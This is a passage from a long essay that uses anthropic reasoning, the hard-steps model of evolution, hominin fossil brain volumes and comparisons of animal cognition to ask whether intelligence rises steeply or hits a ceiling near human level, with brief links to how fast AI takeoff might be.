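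SIA strongly supports premise 2. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as there would be in the hard case, and SIA multiplies the odds by the same amount. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should still be nearly certain of the easy case. Our late arrival and the lack of visible aliens weaken this conclusion slightly. If intelligence usually evolved early and then spread between the stars, few observers would be on an old planet in a galaxy that looks empty. Under SIA, intelligence could therefore be somewhat rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

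This is a strong conclusion to draw from almost no biology, and SIA leads to others that are harder to accept. For example, anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. SSA also has a problem, because its answer can depend on whom we include in the reference class. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) concludes that this choice makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. If that is right, SSA is easier to use, but we still have to choose between it and SIA.

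Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". SIA strongly supports premise 2, and SSA might moderately support it when combined with other evidence about how evolution went. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still relies on their paper to identify which evolutionary evidence is free of selection bias.

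But all of this concerns how hard it is to reach human level, and neither rule is much help in judging what lies beyond it. The universe would contain about the same number of species like us whether intelligence hit a limit just above human level or rose steeply from there, at least until those species built AI. Even someone certain that human intelligence was easy to evolve can't infer from this how long a takeoff would last.

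### Animals outside the human line

Crows, elephants and octopuses are better evidence than our own ancestors about how easily intelligence evolves, because we would be here whether or not those animals were clever. Any ability that humans needed to evolve must appear somewhere in our ancestry, even if it was a one-in-a-trillion accident, but it did not have to appear a second time in an octopus.

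According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. Clever brains therefore evolved several times from very simple ones. This supports the point in *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* that no step from the worm-like ancestor to brains this clever was astronomically unlikely, though earlier steps may have been.

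The worm could still have had a lucky advantage that all these animals inherited. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the early ones may have had some inconspicuous feature that made them easy to build on. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the lineages' common ancestor already had. Clever brains might likewise depend on some old component. Crow and octopus brains might also be poor starting points for anything better, much as a chess program beats every human at chess but is of little use for other tasks.

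Clever animals are least informative about the last step, from roughly their level to ours, because none of them has taken it. That none has is only weak evidence that the step is very hard. The first species to take it will probably become the dominant tool-user and may wipe out its closest competitors, as humans may have done to other hominins. If so, most civilisations would find no near-equals on their planet even if the step were easy.

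Shulman is left with three main possibilities. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm. The step from clever animals to humans may be hard. Or the worm's nervous system may have been a lucky design that was unusually easy to extend. The second possibility would worry an AI developer most, because a system with the abilities of a crow might still lack something very difficult to find.

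### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. He saw no reason for the two times to be related, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star like the Sun lasts. If it usually took much less time, we should probably find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer than such a star lasts. Intelligence would then evolve on only a few lucky planets, usually late in their stars' lives.

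He explained the long wait with hard steps, evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and the complex (eukaryotic) cells that make up animals and plants.

When all the steps succeed in time, the hard ones tend to take similar amounts of time, even if some are much harder than others. Robin Hanson's analogy, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, is someone who has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about the rare people who open all five within the hour. In one such success, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable from their short times, but the other three took similar times, although the fifth is a hundred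 times harder than the third. Even if the fifth lock took a million years on average, its time in a successful attempt would be similar.

This happens because a hard step has almost the same tiny chance of occurring in every year that it is possible. Each possible set of dates is therefore about as likely as any other, and the difficulties cancel out once we consider only the successes. If *n* hard steps all fit within a habitable period *T*, their dates behave like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and the average length of each piece is

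*T*/(*n* + 1)

The last piece is the time left after the final step. Earth will probably remain habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion years, out of about 5.5 billion. Setting 5.5/(*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives *n* = 4.

That estimate is rough. The chance that all *n* steps finish within the first four-fifths of the period is 0.8^*n*, which is 41 percent for four steps and 21 percent for seven. When Carter thought Earth would last as long as the Sun, he proposed one or two steps, but he raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). In a letter to the journal Inference, Hanson summarises later work as finding roughly two to ten. We can't use the timing to show that any steps were hard, but if some were, the timing makes it very unlikely that there were hundreds of hard steps.

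Shulman and Bostrom infer that there has probably been no more than one hard step since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last one produced humans, the other four could have come at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million is about half a percent. Shulman suggests that if most of the difficulty came early, developers might get little warning between AI with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee and AI at human level.

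Catastrophes could weaken this inference. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present. Some of the changes in the last 500 million years could then be unrecognised hard steps.

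Even without catastrophes, the inference is compatible with the human step having been hard. We can't tell from its recent date, because the step that produces observers will always seem recent to them. We need to know how long the step had been possible before it happened. Suppose that animals clever enough to be its starting point had existed for 50 million years, and that a billion habitable years remained. If the step was hard, it was equally likely to come at any point in those 1,050 million years, so the chance that it came in the first 50 million was only about one in twenty. It would be about eight times as likely to have come when it did if it was easy and took 50 million years on average.

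If the step was possible for 500 million years before it happened, this evidence nearly disappears. A hard step would then have had a one in three chance of happening by now, and even the easy step that best fits the date would explain that date hardly any better. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the origin of humans as an unlikely step. But if the step needed an animal at least as clever as a monkey, which seems more plausible, it was possible for much less time.

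### Rare luck or a slow planet

The most pessimistic estimate of Earth's chances comes from Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. For the average waiting time of each, they began by spreading their probability evenly over powers of ten, from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then updated on when the transitions happened, correcting for the fact that nobody would exist to date them if any had come too late.

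Before looking at the dates, they gave an 18 percent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 percent chance of completing all four transitions in time. Afterwards, the probability fell to 0.03 percent. The dates are strong evidence against very short waiting times, because a transition that takes a million years on average would hardly ever take a billion. But the dates can't rule out long ones, because observers will always find that the transitions happened in time, however improbable they are. Average waits of a trillion years and a trillion trillion years therefore fit the dates about equally well.

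The result therefore depends heavily on the longest average wait allowed at the start. If no transition could take more than about 63 billion years on average, the 0.03 percent would become 10 percent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unreasonable, since chemistry and genetics might require an exact combination of many rare events. A biologist who thinks each transition happened gradually might still set a low limit. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, had already found that the starting assumptions mostly determine the answer for the origin of life. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) used different starting assumptions and found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges.

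Even if the pessimistic estimate is right, it may not matter much for AI. Three of the four transitions came before there were any brains, and AI developers don't have to invent cells or sexual reproduction. The step from clever animals to humans could have been easy even if Earth was extraordinarily lucky to get living cells.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. Carter found it hard to think of a reason for intelligence to be greatly delayed, but geologists can think of several. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere reliably reached such levels only 400 to 420 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only about the last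 9 percent of its history. On this account, we came late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for us, and each earlier step may have been likely once conditions allowed it.

They also doubt that a step must be improbable if it seems to have happened only once. Other instances may have died out without trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and this long seemed unique. Then biologists recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

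The first group to succeed at a way of life can also prevent others from succeeding, because newcomers that are still bad at it can't compete. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins or other primates, and that humans then "pulled up the ladder" behind them.

Critics of the hard-steps model don't claim to have refuted it, and its supporters have replies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which transitions had to wait for oxygen. Intelligence looked more likely in that version, but they still gave a probability of over 60 percent that the chance of it arising is less than one in a trillion. This result depends on the same wide range of starting assumptions. Watson added about 1.5 billion years of environmental delays to Carter's model, and the best estimate fell from four hard steps to two or three,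 one of them the origin of humans. That is a sensible compromise, though the model assumes the human step was hard.

Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts on planets around other stars. Atmospheres rich in oxygen from photosynthesis should be very rare if the hard-steps model is right, but common on old planets like Earth if Mills and colleagues are right. Even from a thousand such atmospheres, though, astronomers would learn little about the step from apes to humans, because a planet can have plenty of oxygen without animals like apes ever evolving there.

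### Chimpanzees and leopards

Another way to go beyond a single example is to look at other pairs of species. People who worry about AI often say that it might be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, which survive only where people let them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, asks whether cleverer animals generally dominate the less clever ones they live among. Chimpanzees share some of their range with lions and leopards and are presumably cleverer than both, but they don't control these cats, which sometimes kill them. The post tentatively concludes that humans differ from other animals in kind, so the relationship between humans and chimpanzees doesn't simply result from one species being cleverer. It remains an open question whether a similar divide separates humans from future AI.

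The example of leopards and chimpanzees is useful evidence against the idea that any lead in intelligence brings power. It is less useful for finding where the important divide lies, because the two species also differ in strength, teeth and diet. Two species with similar bodies and diets but different intelligence would make a better comparison. Intelligence also doesn't decide every conflict. One commenter gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other, where the one who visibly can't swerve beats a cleverer one who can.

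The selection effect also applies to these pairs. If some earlier animal had gained the kind of power over its neighbours that humans have, its descendants would probably be the ones comparing species today. We should therefore expect to find no earlier case of complete dominance, however little extra intelligence it takes. Smaller advantages are better evidence, because a clever animal could regularly drive a competitor out of a forest without going on to build cities. The post's writer knows of no general pattern of clever animals displacing competitors, but admits to not being an expert.

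Most of the replies, like Vinding, put the divide at culture. One commenter points out, in effect, that there is still only one example, because no other animal has combined intelligence with large-scale organisation, and that nobody knows where the next threshold is. That seems right. The other pairs suggest that greater intelligence can bring little advantage below some threshold, but they don't show how much it brings above one.

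### How far the gap moves the odds

We can work out how much the gap should change our minds about its cause by comparing three explanations: a ceiling near human level on any mind, a steep rise in intelligence near that level, and a late change in selection. They could overlap, but to simplify the arithmetic we can assume that exactly one is true and give each a starting probability of one third. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each probability by the chance of seeing a gap if that explanation were true, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

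If many lineages had been evolving towards a ceiling, several species should now be just below it, so the chance of a gap might be only 30 percent. With a steep rise, a lineage passes quickly through the levels just below human, so the chance might be 80 percent. A change in selection that affected only one lineage also makes a gap likely, with a chance of perhaps 70 percent. These numbers are only illustrations.

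They also leave out the possibility that the first species to build a civilisation eliminates its near-equals or keeps them from evolving. If it does so 80 percent of the time, whichever explanation is true, a gap is certain in those cases and has its original probability in the other 20 percent. Under the ceiling explanation, the probability of a gap is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

| | Ceiling | Steep rise | Change in selection |
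|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a gap if rivals survive | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Probability after seeing the gap | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Chance of a gap if the first species usually removes rivals | 86% | 96% | 94% |
| Probability after seeing the gap | 31% | 35% | 34% |

If rivals survive, the gap halves the probability of a ceiling. But if the first species usually removes its rivals, all three explanations predict a gap, so finding one barely changes their odds. Someone who was confident of a ceiling or a steep rise would then still be about as confident after learning that no living species is just below humans.

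To change the odds much, we need an observation that is much more likely under some explanations than others. Suppose biologists bred a fast-breeding, sociable animal for its ability to learn from others, and within a few dozen generations it began to accumulate skills. Christiano's explanation, a change in selection, makes this fairly likely because it implies that evolution left easy improvements unmade. If the experiment has a 50 percent chance of success under that explanation and 10 percent under each of the others, success would raise the probability of a change in selection from 33 to 71 percent. Failure would lower it to 22 percent.

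The best evidence for a ceiling would be several distantly related lineages that had each approached human intelligence and then stayed there for millions of years. Suppose the chance of finding this is 20 percent if there is a ceiling, 1 percent if there is a steep rise and 2 percent if selection changed. Finding it would raise the probability of a ceiling from 33 to 87 percent. Not finding it would lower the probability only from 33 to 29 percent, because even with a ceiling we would probably not have found it. The lineages could be extinct, since a species that loses out to a rival can still leave skulls and tools.

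## Is there a gap? Extinct relatives and other clever animals

The gap below humans opened recently, within the last 2 percent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. A little over 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans farther east, the last *Homo erectus* on Java, and probably the metre-tall *Homo floresiensis* on the island of Flores. All these relatives had disappeared by about 30,000 years ago.

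### Brain volumes between ape and human

Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, collected measurements of the inside of hominin skulls, which closely match brain volume. Their figures, with a few additions, are:

| | When it lived (years ago) | Average volume (ml) | Range (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 | |
| *Sahelanthropus* | 7 million | 360–370 | one skull |
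| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 |
| Dmanisi hominins (Georgia) | 1.9 million | 640 | 546–775 |
| Early African *Homo erectus* | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 |
| Asian *Homo erectus* | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 780–1,225 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–241,000 | | 465–610 |
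| Denisovans | at least 146,000 | 1,420 | one skull |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 | 426 | one skull |
| Neanderthals | at least 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 |
| *Homo sapiens* | living | 1,330 | |

Ranges of brain size overlap all the way from *Australopithecus* to living people. No living primate falls between gorillas, which average about 500 ml, and humans. This gap in brain size exists only because the species that filled it died out.

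Researchers had only fragments of Denisovans for fifteen years after identifying them from DNA in a finger bone. Two studies then linked them to a nearly complete skull from Harbin in China, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Iconic ‘Dragon Man’ Skull Offers First Glimpse of What a Denisovan’s Face* (2025). If that skull is typical, Denisovans had brains as large as Neanderthals did. Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, predicted Denisovan skull features from DNA and identified two more skulls, from Dali in China and Kabwe in Zambia, as probably close to Denisovans. Tattersall and colleagues assign both to *Homo heidelbergensis*. The species labels in the table may therefore change without affecting the skull volumes.

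If intelligence rises steeply near human level, a lineage should spend little time just below that level. *Homo erectus* in the broad sense lasted well over a million years with brains that averaged 60 to 70 percent the size of ours. Handaxes appeared early in that time. Apart from improvements in how they were made, Tattersall and colleagues see very little evidence of further new ideas in Africa until *Homo heidelbergensis*. This looks more like a stable way of life than a brief transitional stage.

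If there was a steep rise, the steep part could have begun later, when *Homo heidelbergensis* started making throwing spears, shelters and tools with handles. But that species' brain was only about 8 percent smaller than a living person's, so the threefold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains would then be the wrong figure to use for the steep part.

Researchers also disagree about how brains grew. Tattersall and colleagues think most increases came when new species appeared, and that they happened separately in at least three lineages. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls, repeating the analysis with 1,000 possible family trees to allow for uncertainty about ancestry. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in later species, and fastest in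 Neanderthals.

The Neanderthal result weakens the suggestion that Neanderthals and modern humans had reached the same limit on brain size, since at that limit the brains of both would have stopped getting larger. Ten mostly late Neanderthals on Tattersall and colleagues' list average 1,567 ml, well above the average of 1,415 ml for Neanderthals as a whole. Tattersall and colleagues don't consider the trend clear-cut, but if it is real, Neanderthal brains were still getting larger not long before Neanderthals died out.

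### What Neanderthals could do

Neanderthals are the best candidates for a species slightly less intelligent than humans, or equally intelligent, and the evidence that they could plan is now strong. About 176,000 years ago, builders in Bruniquel Cave in France broke off some 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres from the entrance. They must have brought light with them, and as far as anyone knows, Neanderthals were the only people in Europe at the time.

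In 2025, Lutz Kindler and colleagues reported that Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord in Germany, 125,000 years ago, had collected the bones of at least 172 large animals beside a lake, smashed them into small pieces and probably heated them in water to extract the grease. The same year, Rob Davis and colleagues reported finding baked clay, handaxes cracked by heat and two fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint, at Barnham in England. Pyrite is rare in the area, so some 400,000 years ago people probably brought it there to make fire. The site has no human bones, but the fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals.

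Most of the remaining disputes are about symbols. In 2018 a team dated mineral crusts on top of paintings in three Spanish caves to at least 64,000 years ago, before modern humans are thought to have reached Spain. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of such crusts and make them seem older than they are. Tattersall and colleagues argue that only modern humans think in symbols, which they can rearrange to imagine how the world might be. In their view, earlier hominins relied on a powerful kind of intuition that improved with brain size.

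By their own account, though, *Homo sapiens* had a brain ready for symbols by about 230,000 years ago but did not use symbols until about 100,000 years ago. If our species could have an ability for 130,000 years without leaving any sign of it, the scarcity of Neanderthal art is weak evidence that Neanderthals lacked the ability.

Biological evidence has not settled how intelligent Neanderthals were compared with modern humans either. Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026), in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, note that modern humans seem to have a larger cerebellum than Neanderthals did. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons and contributes to language as well as movement. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the gene TKTL1 differs slightly between Neanderthals and nearly all living people, and that the modern version led to more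 neurons in laboratory-grown brain tissue. Critics pointed out that some living people carry the Neanderthal version. Neanderthals may have been a little less intelligent than modern humans, equally intelligent, or better at some things and worse at others.

### The dispute over *Homo naledi*

*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa at about the time *Homo sapiens* was emerging, but its brain was less than half the size of ours. Cofran and colleagues reconstructed the inside of its most complete skull fifteen times, using other fossils and the human average to fill in the missing parts, and got very similar results each time. The brain's shape was closest to that of Indonesian *Homo erectus*, whose brains were 30 to 80 percent larger. A region of the frontal lobe that people use for speech and toolmaking also looked enlarged and folded in a human way, though the bulge might only reflect how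 the brain sat above the eye sockets.

*Homo naledi* is famous mainly because it may have buried its dead. *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* (Berger, Makhubela and colleagues, 2025) describes skeletons excavated about 30 metres underground in South Africa's Rising Star cave system. Many bones were still joined and supported by sediment, which must therefore have covered the bodies before the flesh decayed. The team argues that slumping or flowing mud does not explain the arrangement, and that other *Homo naledi* dug shallow holes and covered the bodies.

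This would be the earliest known burial, and many archaeologists doubt it. Even some Neanderthal graves that researchers once accepted are now disputed, because bodies can settle into natural hollows. According to Live Science's *No scientific evidence that ancient human relative buried dead and carved art*, critics argued in the *Journal of Human Evolution* in 2023 that there was no convincing evidence for burial or for the engravings the team also reported. Nobody has dated the engravings directly.

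The burial paper's two reviewers disagreed about the 2025 version. One had been unconvinced by the original but thought the new analysis of how the bodies decayed showed repeated, deliberate burial. The other pointed to work suggesting that a nearby chamber once had an opening in its roof. From there, *Homo naledi* could have walked down a gently sloping passage and climbed over a ledge about five metres high, avoiding today's long, difficult route. Easier access would make the bodies' presence less surprising, even if *Homo naledi* had no burial custom.

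In June 2026 the team reported that it had tested 23 teeth from at least 20 *Homo naledi* individuals for a protein that only a gene on the Y chromosome produces, and found the protein in none of them (Wits University, *Protein analysis of Homo naledi fossils finds zero male markers*, 2026). If half the individuals in the cave had been male, the chance of picking 20 females would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The researchers think *Homo naledi* most likely put its dead females in a separate place.

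The one-in-a-million figure rules out coincidence, but it doesn't favour a burial custom over other explanations. Some living men and at least one Neanderthal man lacked the gene. If every male in an isolated population had lost it, all 20 individuals would test as female even if some were male. The researchers consider this very unlikely, but it only has to be likelier than one in a million to be a better explanation than coincidence. Females might also have used the cave more than males did, perhaps for shelter. *Inside the caves where rocks reveal the mysteries of Homo naledi* (Kockott, 2026) still described the wider debate as contentious in September.

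If *Homo naledi* did bury its dead, brain volume is a poor guide to which hominins were closest to us in intelligence. A brain little larger than a chimpanzee's would have been enough for behaviour that archaeologists otherwise know only from Neanderthals and modern humans, and brain organisation would matter more than size. Burial alone would not show that *Homo naledi* was nearly as intelligent as people. Cofran and colleagues think it is too early to credit the species with advanced culture, partly because many other animals respond to their dead.

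### How the other hominins disappeared

The best-established part of this history is that humans interbred with Neanderthals and Denisovans. *Human Origins and the Search for “Missing Links”* puts Neanderthal ancestry in people outside Africa at about 2.5 percent, though later estimates are closer to 2 percent. Denisovans left DNA in people from Southeast Asia, Australia and Melanesia. Humans therefore absorbed some members of both groups.

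Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the Neanderthals' disappearance, however. If two populations merge, each contributes DNA in proportion to its numbers, so a 2 percent share of Neanderthal DNA would mean that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by 49 to 1. Modern humans outside Africa were probably not that numerous when the two groups met. Natural selection has since removed some Neanderthal DNA, and the original share may have been as high as 10 percent. That would still mean a ratio of 9 to 1, so many Neanderthals probably left no living descendants.

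The case for competition depends mostly on timing. Neanderthals had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years, but they disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Tattersall and colleagues credit modern humans with eliminating all their hominin rivals through better planning. There is little direct evidence of fighting. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a rib wound that could have come from a light thrown spear, but nobody knows who inflicted it. Competition for prey would leave even less evidence, since the losers would simply raise fewer children.

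Neanderthals were also few and scattered. DNA from a Neanderthal woman in Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations to test whether they could have died out without modern humans. Inbreeding alone ended only the smallest population, of 50 individuals. When the researchers added random swings in births and deaths and the difficulty of finding mates, populations of every size tested, up to 5,000, could die out within 10,000 years. The simulations show that bad luck could have been enough to end the Neanderthals, but they don't explain why the Neanderthals died out just when modern humans arrived.

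Climate change has the same problem as an explanation, because Neanderthals had already survived several ice ages. In a 2020 simulation by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann, abrupt climate changes had little effect, and Neanderthals died out at about the time they actually did only if modern humans were much better at getting food. Timmermann had to assume this advantage, so the simulation can't show that it existed. Climate is a better explanation on Flores. Michael Gagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that rainfall there declined between about 76,000 and 61,000 years ago, around the time that *Homo floresiensis* and the small elephants it hunted became scarce.

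A shared cause is still more likely than a run of separate accidents. A mammal species lasts about a million years on average. At that rate, a species has about a 6 percent chance of dying out in a given period of 60,000 years, and the chance of Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* all doing so independently is about one in 5,000. The real chance was higher, because small populations are more likely to die out. But during this period modern humans spread through the regions where all three lived, and no other shared cause explains the extinctions as well.

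A more intelligent species does not always eliminate its rivals. *Homo erectus* survived on Java until about 110,000 years ago, although hominins with larger brains had lived in Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. *Homo naledi* also long survived in the same region as larger-brained hominins. Only the late expansion of *Homo sapiens* seems to have eliminated all the other hominins. If an advantage in culture or numbers drove that expansion, individual Neanderthals may have been no less intelligent than individual *Homo sapiens*.

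The earlier calculation assumed that removing rivals leaves a gap below the surviving species. Suppose ten related species were spaced evenly in intelligence from ape to human level, and the most intelligent one spread into the others' territory. It would compete hardest with the species that hunted the same animals and lived in the same places, and those would mostly be the ones closest to it in intelligence. Species that lived differently, such as apes in dense forest, would last longest. A later observer would see a wide gap, although intelligence had risen in even steps.

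### Clever animals outside the human line

Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses never competed with humans as directly as Neanderthals did, so their survival is less surprising. Each can do things that people once thought only humans or apes could do.

In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested whether ravens plan ahead. They taught five ravens to open a box with a particular tool, then took the box away. Later they offered each bird a tray holding the tool and several useless objects, and brought the box back after 15 minutes. In most trials the ravens picked the tool and used it, and they did about as well when they had to wait 17 hours. Critics replied that training had taught the birds to value the tool, so they might have chosen it out of habit without thinking about the future.

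Elephants seem to understand when they need a partner. In a 2011 experiment in Thailand, Joshua Plotnik and colleagues threaded a rope around a table of food so that two elephants had to pull both ends at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out and neither got anything. Elephants that arrived first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for their partner, and they rarely pulled if the partner could not reach the rope. One young elephant got the food with much less work by standing on her end while her partner did all the pulling, which the researchers had not taught her to do.

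Bottlenose dolphins can recognise the whistles of former companions after 20 years apart. Some in Australia carry sponges to protect their snouts while searching the seabed, a habit that daughters learn from their mothers. Octopuses in Indonesia carry halves of coconut shells across open sand and later fit them together as a shelter. Most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two, before they could teach their young anything. If that keeps them from accumulating skills over generations, a better brain might not help them much.

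Such feats are hard to compare because each suits a different body and way of life. Evan MacLean and colleagues tried to get around this problem by giving 36 species the same tests of self-control. In one, an animal had to reach around a transparent barrier to get food instead of bumping into it. SAPIENS reports that chimpanzees and gorillas were among the best. Absolute brain size predicted the results better than brain size relative to the body, but some birds did better than primates with brains five times as large. When Herculano-Houzel used the number of neurons in the cortex, or its equivalent in birds, instead of brain size, much of that anomaly disappeared. A Eurasian jay's brain is smaller than a walnut, but its equivalent of the cortex has nearly 530 million neurons.

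A single test of self-control still can't place species on a scale of intelligence. When Kabadayi and colleagues later gave ravens the barrier test, the birds never failed, matching the best result for great apes. Since no one can score above 100 percent, the test can't rank ravens, chimpanzees and people against each other.

An informal comparison paired grey parrots with owl monkeys, which each have about 1.5 billion neurons, and macaws with squirrel monkeys, which each have a little over 3 billion. More than 80 people without special training read descriptions of the animals' behaviour and judged how much thought it seemed to require. They rated the macaw and the squirrel monkey above the other two, but did not consistently favour birds or monkeys. Only the two animals with more neurons had a record of using tools in the wild.

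This is weak evidence, because it rests on four species, untrained judges and patchy records of behaviour, but it fits the self-control results. Bird and primate brains have very different structures, yet ability seems to rise with the number of neurons in both. Evolution has therefore produced at least two good ways to arrange a brain. But no bird has nearly as many neurons as a human, so we can't tell whether a bird brain with that many would also be capable of science.

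### One scale or many

Calling a species "just below" humans assumes that we can rank animals by intelligence. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects this and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He thinks of intelligence as many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly challenges anyone to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla correctly, and says there is no scientific evidence that such a ranking exists.

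The usual measures support him, since each puts a different animal next to humans. Humans score about 7.5 on brain size relative to what is normal for the body, and dolphins score about 5. Chimpanzees score only 2.2 to 2.5, about the same as squirrel monkeys. Some whales may have more neurons in the cortex than humans, as one study found about 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale. Elephants and whales rank first in brain volume. Results can differ even between similar tests. Cofran and colleagues note that larger-brained primates did better in some comparisons, but that lemurs have matched larger-brained monkeys and apes on many tasks.

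Kelly goes too far, however, when he concludes that comparisons are meaningless, because we can rank some pairs of species even if we can't put every species in a single line. If two species differ on ten unrelated abilities, and either is equally likely to be ahead on each, the chance that one of them is ahead on all ten is 1 in 512. So if abilities were unrelated, we would hardly ever find one species ahead of another on nearly everything. Yet adult humans are ahead of chimpanzees on almost every mental test researchers have tried. The best-known exception is a task in which chimpanzees remembered the positions of numbers that appeared briefly on a screen, and people who practised seem to have caught up.

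A species can also be "just below" humans in one particular ability. No living animal comes close to humans at learning a language with grammar, or at building on what earlier generations discovered. The gap is much smaller in short-term memory and simple physical reasoning, and some animals are better than us at remembering where food is hidden. Neanderthals and Denisovans were probably close to accumulating knowledge indefinitely, while crows and elephants are far from it. But closeness to that point does not measure individual intelligence, because whether a species accumulates knowledge depends partly on its numbers, lifespan and social life.

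Anyone arguing about a steep rise or a ceiling therefore needs to say which ability they mean. A small improvement in copying might have made human technology take off without making anyone much better at physical reasoning. Kelly asks how we know that humans are not already at the maximum. His squirrels remember hiding places better than we do, so humans can't be at the limit for that kind of memory. Humans could still be close to a limit on some other ability, but we would have to look for that separately.

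## What kept human brains from growing further

The known disadvantages of a large brain are serious enough to explain why human brains stopped growing, even if there is no limit on thinking. Some of these disadvantages apply only to animals. The trade-offs between abilities that Hills and Hertwig describe add to them.

### Energy

The adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's resting energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the share at 3 to 4 percent in most mammals and about 8 percent in monkeys and apes. The share is far higher in human children than in adults, at about 87 percent in newborns and 44 percent in five-year-olds.

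In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman said that doubling the brain would raise its share of the body's energy from 20 to 40 percent. That is right if the body's total energy use stays the same, which would leave the other organs with a quarter less. If the person eats more instead, the total rises by a fifth and the brain uses a third of it. Doubling would be much harder for a five-year-old, whose brain already uses 44 percent of the body's energy at rest. The child would need 44 percent more resting energy, or the other organs would have to function on about a fifth of what they had.

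Humans seem to have met part of the energy demand of a larger brain by using more energy overall. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured daily energy use in people and apes. After adjusting for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, so our extra 58 billion neurons would use about 350.

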